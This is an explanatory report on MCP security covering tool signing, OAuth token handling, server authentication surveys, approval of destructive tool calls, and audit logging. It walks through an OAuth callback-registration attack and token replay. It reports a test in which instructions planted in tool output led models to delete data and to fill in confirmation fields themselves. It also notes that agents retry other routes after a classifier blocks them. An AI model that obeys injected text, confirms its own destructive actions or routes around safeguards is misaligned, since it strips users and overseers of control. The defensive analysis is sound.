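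Signing establishes who produced a definition or package. The developer signs each release with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which the host uses to check that the release came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *MCP-38* that MCP does not require any such proof, so trust depends on a web address or a local file path. They recommend signing, and identifying packages by a hash of their contents. Older package registries took about a decade to build similar protections.

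A signature would expose an impostor who takes over an abandoned account without the old key, provided the host has a record of which key the developer uses. Unlike pinning, it lets honest updates through without interrupting the user. But it also lets through harmful updates from the real developer or from a thief who has the developer's key. The PDF tool could have a valid signature despite its false description.

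Kraishan's main recommendation is for the registry to store the tool definitions of every version. A host could then show the user exactly what had changed, and researchers could scan definitions without having to find the source code. A remote server could still send definitions that differ from those its developer had published, so the host would have to compare what it receives with the registry's copy. For a server outside the registry, there would be no copy to compare.

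When any of these checks reveals a change, someone has to decide whether to accept it. Kraishan proposes that a move to a different hostname should always require the user's consent again. Asking for consent after every change could be tiresome. If 3.3% of descriptions change in a month and servers change independently, a user with a dozen servers has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one new description each month. The chance of seeing at least one change of any kind to a registry entry is nearly four in five. Tool definitions probably change even more often.

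A host could reduce the interruptions by asking the user only when a tool gains an input, loses its read-only label or moves to a new address. But attackers poison a tool by rewording its description, which is also the most common harmless edit. The host would therefore need to scan new wording automatically and ask the user about anything suspicious, and the user would get no warning of an attack the scanner missed.

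Chen and colleagues tried to detect changes in behaviour directly. Their system records a tool's responses to a set of test inputs when the tool is approved. Later it resends some of those inputs, without revealing in advance which ones, and refuses the tool if the responses differ too much. In a trial with altered servers, wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose altered behaviour the test inputs did not trigger.

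This method suits tools that only look things up. A full check took up to 512 calls, and a host can't send hundreds of emails to find out whether `send_email` has changed. The host could run the tests on a dummy account, but a server that delivered every message and secretly sent a copy to an attacker would still return the expected response.

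## How does a server know who is calling?

A remote server has a web address, and anyone who finds it can send the server a request to cancel a calendar event. Before acting, the server needs evidence of whose calendar the request concerns and what that person has allowed. In MCP, this evidence is normally a token that the client attaches to its requests. Anyone who holds a token can use it, so the rules are meant to make tokens hard to steal and to limit what a thief can do with one.

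These rules apply only to remote servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that local servers read their credentials from settings on the user's machine instead.

### From sign-in to token

An authorization server is a program that signs users in and issues tokens. The calendar company may run its own or use another company's.

Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a client gets a token in five steps:

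1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and points the client to a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client makes up a random secret and opens the authorization server's sign-in page in the user's browser. The link contains a scrambled form of the secret, the client's ID, a callback address for the reply, and the address of the MCP server that the token is for.
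3. The user signs in and agrees. The authorization server sends the browser to the callback address with a code that works once.
4. The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the scrambled form and issues a token.
5. The client repeats its request with the token. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that it names this server as its destination.

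The secret is part of a safeguard called PKCE. A thief who intercepts the code on its way through the browser can't exchange it for a token without the secret.

### A token at the wrong server

Suppose Ana uses one work account to sign in to both the calendar server and a train timetable server. The same authorization server issues a token for each. Decoded, the timetable token might look like this:

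```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://timetable.example/mcp",
  "scope": "read write",
  "exp": 1785578400
}
```

The timetable server's dishonest operator copies the token from an incoming request and sends it to the calendar server with an instruction to cancel Ana's meeting. The token is genuine, has not expired and belongs to Ana. If the calendar server checks only those three things, it cancels the meeting. It also needs to check the `aud` (audience) field, which shows that the token is for the timetable server.

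A second mistake is to forward a token. The calendar server uses a separate mail service to tell guests about cancellations, and its developer could pass Ana's calendar token to that service. The mail service will accept the token only if it also ignores the token's audience. It may then treat the token as proof that the calendar server is calling, or assume that the calendar server has already checked it. Anyone who steals Ana's calendar token can then send email in her name.

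MCP has prohibited forwarding tokens since June 2025. The calendar server must get a second token issued for the mail service, so a stolen calendar token is useless there. Some developers do forward tokens, though. Kraishan hand-checked 42 cases in which a scanner had flagged server code for this fault and confirmed 33.

### Five versions of the rules

MCP's developers added these protections in stages:

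| Version | Main change | How an unknown client gets an ID |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No shared rules for authorization | No shared method |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, with PKCE for every client | Open registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for, and servers must check it and never forward it | Open registration recommended |
| November 2025 | Clients can request further permissions as they need them | Client metadata documents recommended, open registration optional |
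| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server a reply came from, if the reply names one | Client metadata documents recommended, open registration deprecated |

Accounts of these versions disagree about what is mandatory. For example, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth 2.1 as the mandatory framework for remote connections from March 2025. But the Model Context Protocol specification of that month makes authorization optional, as does every version since. The first version (Model Context Protocol, 2024) left clients and servers to agree on their own methods.

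The requirements in the table therefore apply only to software that chooses to support MCP authorization. A remote server that accepts any caller still complies with MCP, but one that uses MCP's OAuth rules must check each token's audience to comply.

Open registration, formally Dynamic Client Registration, lets any program send an authorization server a name and a callback address and receive a client ID immediately. It was convenient because a host's developer can't know in advance which servers users will add. But the authorization server can't verify the program's identity, so an attacker can register under the name of a well-known application and supply their own callback address.

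In *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, Carleton and Parecki (2025) proposed using a web address as the client's ID. The developer publishes a file at that address listing the application's name and permitted callback addresses. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the authorization server must reject any callback address that is not in the file, which an attacker can't edit because it is on the developer's website.

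The attacker can still publish a similar file on another site, so the user or the authorization server has to check the domain. Desktop applications are also vulnerable because their callback address is usually on the user's machine, where another program may be able to receive the reply. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that metadata documents alone cannot prevent this kind of impersonation, and recommends an extra warning on the sign-in page.

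The July 2026 check protects against a mix-up attack, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server tricks a client into sending it a code issued by a legitimate one. The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes this as a greater problem for MCP because one client connects to many servers. The client now records which authorization server it expects a reply from and compares that with the `iss` value in the reply. But authorization servers are only advised to include this value. If it is missing and the authorization server has not announced support for it, the client proceeds.

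Open registration still works, but the list of deprecated features from Model Context Protocol (2026) allows it to be removed in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027.

### How many live servers ask for sign-in?

Zhou and colleagues measured what remote servers required in practice. They searched FOFA and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected services, and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand, and all but one were MCP servers.

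Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) opened their tools to any caller. Another 2,312 (29%) required a fixed key, a string that the operator issues and the user typically pastes into the host's settings. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Fixed keys can work well for a server with one user, but they offer no standard way for many users to sign in and link their own accounts.

An open server isn't necessarily a mistake, since a tool that searches public documentation may have nothing to protect. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, gave access to a company's customer database. The company had intended the server for internal use but had not set up authentication, so anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, email addresses,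 phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers do not report how many servers they examined, so this case can't show how often open servers expose sensitive data.

### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

The researchers then tested whether servers with OAuth had implemented it correctly. Their test client had to register automatically, so they started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised open registration. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to require no authentication, and 7 that replied without waiting for the user to do anything. They could not test another 573: 316 were behind strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 50 did not support registration. That left 119 servers to test.

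All 119 had at least one flaw. The most common, in 114 servers (95.8%), was open registration that accepted any callback address. An attacker can exploit it as follows:

1. The attacker registers a client with a callback address on the attacker's own website.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the real sign-in page, containing the new client's ID.
3. The victim signs in and agrees, and the authorization server sends the code to the attacker.
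4. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the server as the victim.

PKCE does not help here, because the attacker created the link and knows the secret. It would help against a thief who only intercepts a code, but 81 servers (68.1%) accepted requests without PKCE or with a weakened form of it. On 72 servers (60.5%), the consent page did not show where the code would go, which made a malicious link harder to notice. Twenty-eight servers (23.5%) did not strictly compare the callback address in a request with the registered one. The paper reports 325 flaws in total, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

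Zhou and colleagues confirmed each flaw by hand using their own accounts, and stopped before taking over anyone else's. They obtained nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for the registration flaw. They suspect that many developers implemented only what sign-in needed to work. A server that accepts any callback address still works with every legitimate client, so its developer gets no error message.

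The study supports the conclusion that public MCP servers which let strangers register clients rarely check where those clients send their users. The figure of 100% doesn't apply to all OAuth servers, because the 119 make up less than 5% of the 2,428, and the researchers selected them for having open registration, the feature with the most common flaw. The selection also left out servers behind company access controls, which are probably better protected than most.

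OAuth outside MCP has similar problems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 OAuth providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could bypass PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it. MCP's 68.1% is higher, but it comes from a much more selective sample.

### Why estimates of open servers differ

After correction, Kraishan's census of registry servers found unauthenticated exposure in the code of about 6.8% of them. Zhou and colleagues' figure was 40.55%, but the two results measure different things.

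Many of the servers in Kraishan's census run locally and don't need sign-in. Only 35.9% of the registry's version records list a remote address. If the same share of the scanned servers were remote, and all the real findings were among them, the rate for remote servers would be about 19%. This rough calculation suggests that the difference in population accounts for a large part of the gap.

Kraishan also counted each server in the registry once, no matter how many people had installed it, whereas an internet scan counts every installation it can reach. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that 42.6% of the services its scan found had exactly the same set of tool names as at least one other service. One popular program with no sign-in could therefore add hundreds of open servers to a scan's count.

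Finally, Kraishan searched source code for patterns and never contacted a running server. A program may support sign-in even though its operator has left it off, and only a live test would find that. The search could also miss sign-in that an operator has added by putting a gateway in front of the code.

Zhou and colleagues' figure is biased because the search engines they used can miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which large companies often use. The count may also include many duplicates, since more than a third of the servers with open registration were duplicated. The figure is the best available estimate for servers that anyone can find on the open internet, but the share is probably lower among the well-known services that most users connect to.

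Other scans have produced even higher figures. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. In July 2025, the security company Knostic asked exposed servers for their tool lists without signing in. According to Identra's *How does MCP authentication work?*, all 119 servers that Knostic checked by hand provided them. (These are not the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested.)

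| Study | Servers examined | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 registry servers with public code | Code that exposes a server without authentication | 6.8% after correction |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Tools open to any caller | 40.55% |
| Padilla | 414 live remote servers | No OAuth | 91.8% |
| Knostic | 119 exposed servers | Tool list available without sign-in | 100% |

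Padilla's figure includes servers with fixed keys, so it is higher than the share of open servers. By the same measure, 69.55% of the servers Zhou and colleagues studied lacked OAuth. Padilla's sample may also contain more short-lived experiments. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

Censys counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Its scanner had started only on 24 April, so the increase mostly reflects better coverage. The scanner did not sign in and probably missed servers that refuse a caller's first message, so its total can't be used to estimate what share of servers are open. TrendAI's count of 492 unprotected servers can't be used for this either, because it excludes protected servers.

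### Limiting what a token can do

Even when sign-in works correctly, someone may steal a token or an agent may misuse one. Each token carries named permissions called scopes, such as `calendar:read`, and keeping them narrow limits the damage. When the calendar server first refuses a request, it should list the scopes the request needs, and the client should ask for only those.

Suppose the user has only looked up events so far. If a malicious invitation leads the model to call `cancel_event`, the server rejects the call because the token lacks `calendar:write`. The client can then ask the user to grant that scope, which MCP calls step-up authorization. This gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong, though a user who is used to such requests may simply agree.

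In practice, scopes may be broader than this. Under MCP's guidelines, a client should ask for all the scopes a server advertises if the server doesn't list the ones needed for a request. When the client requests an additional scope, it should request its earlier ones again so that the new token still includes them. Tokens therefore tend to gain permissions as a user tries more of a server's tools. The server's developer also decides how finely to divide permissions, and a client can't request read-only access if the server has just one scope for everything.

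Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a token. The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived tokens but sets no maximum. If tokens last an hour, one copied from an old log is probably useless. The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to sign in every hour. For desktop applications and other clients that can't keep a permanent secret, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it.

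A fixed key may work until someone cancels it, so the 29% of servers that use fixed keys may lack the protection of a short lifetime. Short lifetimes help less against a thief who acts immediately, since an automated program can copy a large mailbox well within an hour.

### Sign-in managed by an employer

In a company with 500 employees and 20 MCP servers, employees might have to make 10,000 access decisions. Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves those decisions to the employer. The company's identity provider, the system that signs employees in to work applications, grants them access to the servers the company has approved. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) dates the release of Enterprise-Managed Authorization to 18 June 2026.

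Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes Cross App Access, a similar shift from the individual to the organisation, as part of the November 2025 version. The official list of changes for that version doesn't mention it. The protocol's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists Enterprise-Managed Authorization as an extension, so developers can choose whether to support it.

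The main benefit for a company is that its security team can review a server once and withdraw everyone's access from one place. But if the team approves a bad server, many employees may get access to it without a chance to refuse. The extension also doesn't help people who add servers at home.

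## Does anyone approve a destructive call?

Signing in gives an agent access to a user's calendar, but cancelling a meeting calls for separate approval. In MCP, either the host or the server can request that approval, and each can leave the request to the other.

### Three ways to involve the user

The first mechanism is the annotation, a label such as `destructiveHint: true` on `cancel_event`. The label doesn't block the call, but a host can use it to decide when to ask the user. When developers proposed annotations, MCP co-creator Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a label it couldn't trust, according to the Model Context Protocol project. The final rule lets each client decide how much to trust a label. A dishonest server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Even an accurate label covers only one tool, and the danger often comes from combining tools. A tool that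 searches a mailbox becomes much riskier when the same agent can also read strangers' web pages and send messages.

The second mechanism is the host's own prompt before it forwards a call, which MCP recommends but does not require.

The third is elicitation, the server's own question to the user. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the host shows the question, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. The calendar server's question might look like this:

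```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Cancel 'Budget review' and email its 14 guests?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
      "required": ["confirm"]
    }
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lets the user accept, decline or dismiss a server's question. The server can also send the user to a web page, and must do so to collect passwords and payment details.

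Elicitation works only if the host supports it, and a server must not send a question to a client that hasn't declared support. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, point out that the specification does not settle whether the server should then proceed or refuse. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) partly answers this: a server must return an error if it needs a missing feature to process a request. But the server's developer decides whether a confirmation is needed, so a server can comply with MCP whether it refuses to cancel the event without an answer or cancels it anyway.

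Some developers rely on the host to confirm destructive calls. Yao and colleagues found a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, also proceeds by default when it can't ask for confirmation.

### How servers confirm

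Yao and colleagues studied both sides by reading source code. The official registry listed 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 were public, unarchived, original repositories in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. From these, they took the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. They counted a tool as destructive if a call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

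A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in the sample and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. The researchers set aside 100 that they had used to develop the program and drew 366 from the rest. Two language models from different companies labelled each tool independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The models judged 269 of the tools destructive and assigned each one of five grades of confirmation:

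| Grade | What happens when the model calls the tool | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | It runs, and has no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | It runs, but has a destructive label | 20% |
| T2 | It runs if the model supplies a confirmation | 8.9% |
| T3 | The server asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs the tool | 0.2% |
| T4 | The server refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

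Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They chose the same grade for 58. They were sure whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five, the models had counted a harmless or reversible action, such as renaming a project, as destructive. The grades therefore seem reliable, but the models' count of destructive tools is somewhat too high.

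An estimated 90% of destructive tools had no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). This estimate depends heavily on 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full, because the program used to flag destructive tools had caught only 54 of the 319 in those repositories. For the same reason, the split between labelled and unlabelled tools is very uncertain, and the interval for unlabelled tools alone runs from 43% to 88%. The combined estimate is steadier, staying between 87% and 91% when any one of the repositories with missed tools is left out.

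Few servers used elicitation. Of the 1,000 repositories, 19 had tools that by default prompted the user before a destructive action, and these tools numbered 168. When the host couldn't relay the prompt, 38 of the tools blocked the action and 30 ran it anyway. The other 100 accepted a confirmation from the model, typically an input such as `confirm: true`, which the model fills in without a person's approval.

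### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues also examined 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents). They used an AI coding agent to trace how a fresh installation of each host handled an ordinary MCP call. A second agent, from another company, repeated this for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result each time.

Of the 41 hosts, 32 had no approval step by default. These were 16 of the applications, including Cline, Goose and LibreChat, and all 16 kits. Seven hosts, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, prompted the user. Codex CLI decided from annotations, and Qwen Code used a language model to judge each call. On the 39 hosts other than Codex CLI and Qwen Code, a destructive label did not change what happened. Server developers who add the label may therefore expect a warning that users never see.

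The result for kits is less alarming than it looks, because a kit has no screen of its own and 12 of the 16 offered an approval setting or a place to insert a check. Developers can use these to require approval before destructive calls, but an agent copied from the basic example never asks for it.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 37.2% could hold a tool call until the user approved it. This figure includes any application whose code contained an approval step. Yao and colleagues counted only steps that were on by default, and found them in 8 of their 25 applications (32%), not including Qwen Code. Majeed and colleagues also found that 77.2% of their sample had switches for turning servers or tools on and off. A user can disable `cancel_event` entirely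 with such a switch, but can't use it to block only the call that would cancel the wrong meeting.

### Putting the two sides together

Either the application or the server can prevent a destructive call from running without a person's approval, so Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, weighted to represent the registry, neither side enforced approval. The result depended almost entirely on the application's default. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) had no approval step, and the servers' questions and refusals reduced the unapproved share by only about three percentage points.

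The figure depends on the choice of applications. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowered it to 47.5%, so almost none of the unapproved pairs involved those seven. The researchers relied on documentation for these products because they couldn't read the code. They also gave every application equal weight, however many users it had. The result covers software combinations in their default state, so the share of real deletions that nobody approves could be higher or lower.

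To see whether a missing approval step matters, the researchers connected four of the kits to a harmless test server and planted a deletion instruction in text that one of its tools returned. Of the five low-cost models they used, one never made the deletion, and the other four made it in 479 of 960 runs. When the server required a confirmation input, the models often supplied it themselves. Stronger models may resist such instructions better, but in these set-ups only the model's resistance protected the user.

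### Two ways to close the gap

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen to the application pairs if defaults changed. The last column of this table covers tools that the program had flagged but the models judged not to be destructive:

| Default behaviour | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses | User has to approve a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
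| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool's label marks it safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying every elicitation would achieve little, because most servers never send one. Prompting by the host works much better because MCP treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so the host would prompt even if the server's developer never thought about safety. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose developers labelled them read-only or non-destructive. That figure is probably too low, since counting the tools that the program missed raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

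Making servers refuse destructive calls would eliminate unapproved ones but break most combinations of host and server. Servers would also refuse some calls that the user had already approved, because they have no access to the host's approval dialog. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains approval, so that a server refuses only when nobody has asked the user, but the server would have to rely on that declaration.

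The last column shows the burden of host prompts on users, with the share rising from 32.5% to 82.6%. Missing labels cause much of this increase. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 local servers at random from the npm packages in the registry and managed to start 195. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers. Developers had labelled either all of a server's tools or none, with 72 servers fully labelled and 122 completely unlabelled. If hosts prompted for everything not labelled safe, a user of one of those 122 servers would have to approve every call, including simple searches.

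Developers could remove many of these prompts by labelling their read-only tools, which takes one line per tool. Hosts would then rely more on labels that nobody has checked, so a malicious server would gain more by mislabelling its tools.

### Approving without reading

Yao and colleagues recorded whether an approval step existed, not whether users paid attention to it. Extra prompts can reduce that attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on security warnings and permission prompts, which found that people pay less attention to a warning as it repeats and often don't understand the request.

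People who use agents seem to form the same habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because most prompts concern safe commands. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99%.

A more informative test used commands known to be dangerous. The software vendor Hyrax reports from Anthropic's data that human testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains the decline, but even fresh testers missed more than four in five, so many of the misses must have another cause, such as prompts that are hard to understand.

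The benefit of prompting by default depends on how often people block unwanted calls. Suppose attackers trigger 100 unwanted destructive calls, spread evenly across Yao and colleagues' application pairs. About 35 would reach a person at present, and about 94 would if every host prompted unless a label marked the tool safe. If people blocked 13.6% of the calls they saw, they would stop about 5 at present and 13 with default prompting. They might block a larger share if the dialog named the file or meeting affected instead of showing a programmer's command. But they might block a smaller share because they would also see many more prompts for harmless tools.

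Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type, at 36%, was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, the category closest to MCP. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved actions without close review. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among the rest. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, but it suggests that warning people about the risks is not enough.

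Repeated approval is also a poor sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some of it to fatigue and pressure to deliver. A host that stopped asking about an action because the user had approved it many times could be relying on approvals given without much thought.

Better wording has limits too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. In one case, the agent requested approval to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Because the researchers collected only reports of damage, their data can't show how often prompts prevent it.

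### Alternatives to asking every time

If a user can reverse an action, the host has less reason to ask first. A file server can move deleted files to a recycle bin, and a calendar server can restore a cancelled event. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from a mistake. But undo only helps if the user notices the mistake in time, and it can't recall the emails that the calendar server sent to 14 guests.

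Previews make the remaining decisions easier. For example, a server can list the files it would delete before deleting them. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show code before and after a change, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, but this may be because those developers are more careful in general. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in deployed products still show only the raw command.

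Some agents show the user a whole plan instead. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. That suggests they read plans more closely, although they may reject many for reasons of taste rather than safety. Approving a plan can't protect the user from a malicious invitation the agent reads afterwards, unless the host holds the agent to the plan.

Limits on tool calls and spending still apply when nobody reads the approval requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to limit how often clients call their tools, but it doesn't specify a rate. A payment service could also require a new approval before an agent spends more than $200 a day. An attacker could still take $200 each day until somebody noticed, so the limit has to match what the user can afford to lose. The model must not be able to raise the limit, just as it should not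 be able to set its own confirmation input.

A host can also confine the agent to a sandbox and automatically approve everything it does there. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that this cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox on the user's laptop can confine a local server, but it can't control what a remote calendar server does with a valid token, so the equivalent for a remote server is a token with narrow scopes.

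Automatic classifiers replace human approval for most calls. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in several Claude Code plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem dangerous. In the test with 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937 (89%), far more than the human testers did, and its performance did not decline over a session. For routine coding commands, this is a strong argument against asking the user every time.

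The classifier still missed 116 commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents tend to look for another route after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, an agent that tried six times would get through at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, though, and auto mode eventually asks the user if the agent keeps trying blocked actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous, and recommends isolated environments. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

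A sensible host would combine these measures and ask for approval only before actions that nobody can undo or limit. It could let the agent cancel a private calendar entry without asking, but show the user the guest list before cancelling a meeting. MCP's annotations don't support that distinction, because `cancel_event` has one label for both cases. The MCP working group on annotations lists per-call labels as an open question.

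## What can be monitored, and by whom?

Users often click through the approval step before a tool call. A record of the call can help someone work out afterwards what went wrong, if it is detailed enough and somebody reviews it.

### What a useful record contains

Suppose Ana asks a chat application to email the agenda for Thursday's budget review to the guests. The application gets the guest list from a calendar server and sends the email through a separate mail server. The next day, Pat, who works for a competitor, replies to thank Ana for the agenda.

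The host's record of the second call might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-08T10:02:19Z",
  "trace": "7c1e0b52a9d84f6e8b3d21f05a6c9e47",
  "user": "ana",
  "host": "chat-app 3.2",
  "server": "https://mail.example/mcp",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "definition_hash": "9f2c41...",
  "input": { "to": ["(15 addresses)"], "subject": "Budget review agenda" },
  "result": "sent",
  "approval": { "by": "ana", "shown": ["tool", "subject"] }
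}
```

The trace is an identifier shared by all the calls made for one request. The definition hash, which a host computes for pinning, identifies exactly which description the model read. A server's version number is less reliable, since a developer can change a description without changing the number.

An investigator could work backwards from the email:

1. The mail server's record shows that Ana's account sent the message to 15 addresses, including Pat's. It doesn't show where the addresses came from.
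2. The trace identifier leads to the host's records, which contain an earlier call to the calendar server for the same request.
3. The result of that call lists 15 guests, including Pat, so the model copied the list correctly. If Pat had not been on it, the investigator would search the rest of the model's input for the address. If it wasn't there either, the model probably made it up.
4. The calendar's own history shows that a colleague invited Pat by mistake.
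5. The approval field shows that Ana approved the call, but the dialog displayed only the tool and the subject line.

The company should therefore correct the invitation and change the dialog. With only the mail server's record, it might have blamed the model.

No party has all of this information:

| Information | Host | Gateway | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | Yes | No | No |
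| Whose account the call used | Yes | Yes, if it checks the token | Yes |
| Tool name, input and result | Yes | For calls that pass through it | For its own tools |
| Definition the model read | Yes | The copy it forwarded | The copy it sent |
| Whether the user approved | Yes | Only answers to a server's question | Only answers to its own question |
| What the server did with the input | No | No | Yes |

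If the host uses a model over a network, the company that runs the model also receives the conversation and the tool results. Pat and the other guests see only the email.

### What MCP provides

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supplies some of these details but does not require anyone to store them. Since July 2026, every request to a remote server must include an `Mcp-Method` header, and a tool call must also include `Mcp-Name`. For Ana's email, the two headers would contain `tools/call` and `send_email`. The headers are meant to let gateways count, route or block calls. A log also needs the server's address, because different servers can use the same tool name.

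The headers repeat information from the body, so a malicious client could put `search` in the header and `send_email` in the body. A gateway that read only the header would let the call through. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal for these headers requires the server to reject a request if the two don't match. Servers that follow older versions of MCP may not check, so the proposal recommends that gateways enforcing policy through the headers refuse requests that use those versions. If a company doesn't trust the server to check, its gateway has to read the body.

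A client can also send the trace identifier with each request, in a field called `traceparent`. Model Context Protocol documented this convention because developers might otherwise give the field different names, which would break the link between their records. Sending it is optional. The official Ruby kit passes the field on unchanged, but developers have to connect it to their own tracing system, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software, notes that clients and servers produce separate traces by default. Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match records by time and content, which is difficult when hundreds of employees use the same mail server.

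A trace identifier doesn't establish who made a request. A Kubernetes project proposal would send the trace with an ID for the user who delegated authority to the agent. According to its changelog, MCP also recommends that clients and servers state their identity in every message. But the sender fills in these fields and could lie, so a verified token is better evidence of whose account was used.

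MCP's Logging feature lets a server send messages such as warnings to the client. Despite its name, it has never been an audit log, because the server's developer decides what the messages contain. A server that leaked a file could leave that out. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a server may send these messages only if the client asks for them in its request.

The same version deprecated Logging. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) argued that established logging tools work better and that the feature made MCP harder to implement. Logging still works, but developers who use it in the official Python SDK now see a warning.

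In May 2026, the NSA criticized MCP for leaving developers to define their own audit requirements. MCP's July version makes records easier to link but doesn't require anyone to keep them. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. An investigator should be able to follow a sequence of actions across sessions, and the software should detect repeated or malformed requests and failed authorizations. The agency also advises companies to feed these records into the systems their security teams already monitor.

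### How a gateway works

A company with a gateway sets up its employees' hosts to connect to the gateway instead of directly to each server. When the model requests Ana's email, the gateway might do the following:

1. It checks Ana's sign-in and whether Ana may use `send_email` on this server.
2. It checks the call against the company's limits, such as a maximum number of emails per minute.
3. It forwards the call with a token that the mail server accepts.
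4. It scans the result before returning it to the host.
5. It records the call and any decision to block it.

IBM's gateway, ContextForge, creates a trace entry for every web request, according to *OpenTelemetry Integration*. The gateway also traces tool calls and the plug-ins that run alongside them, and can pass the trace identifier to other systems.

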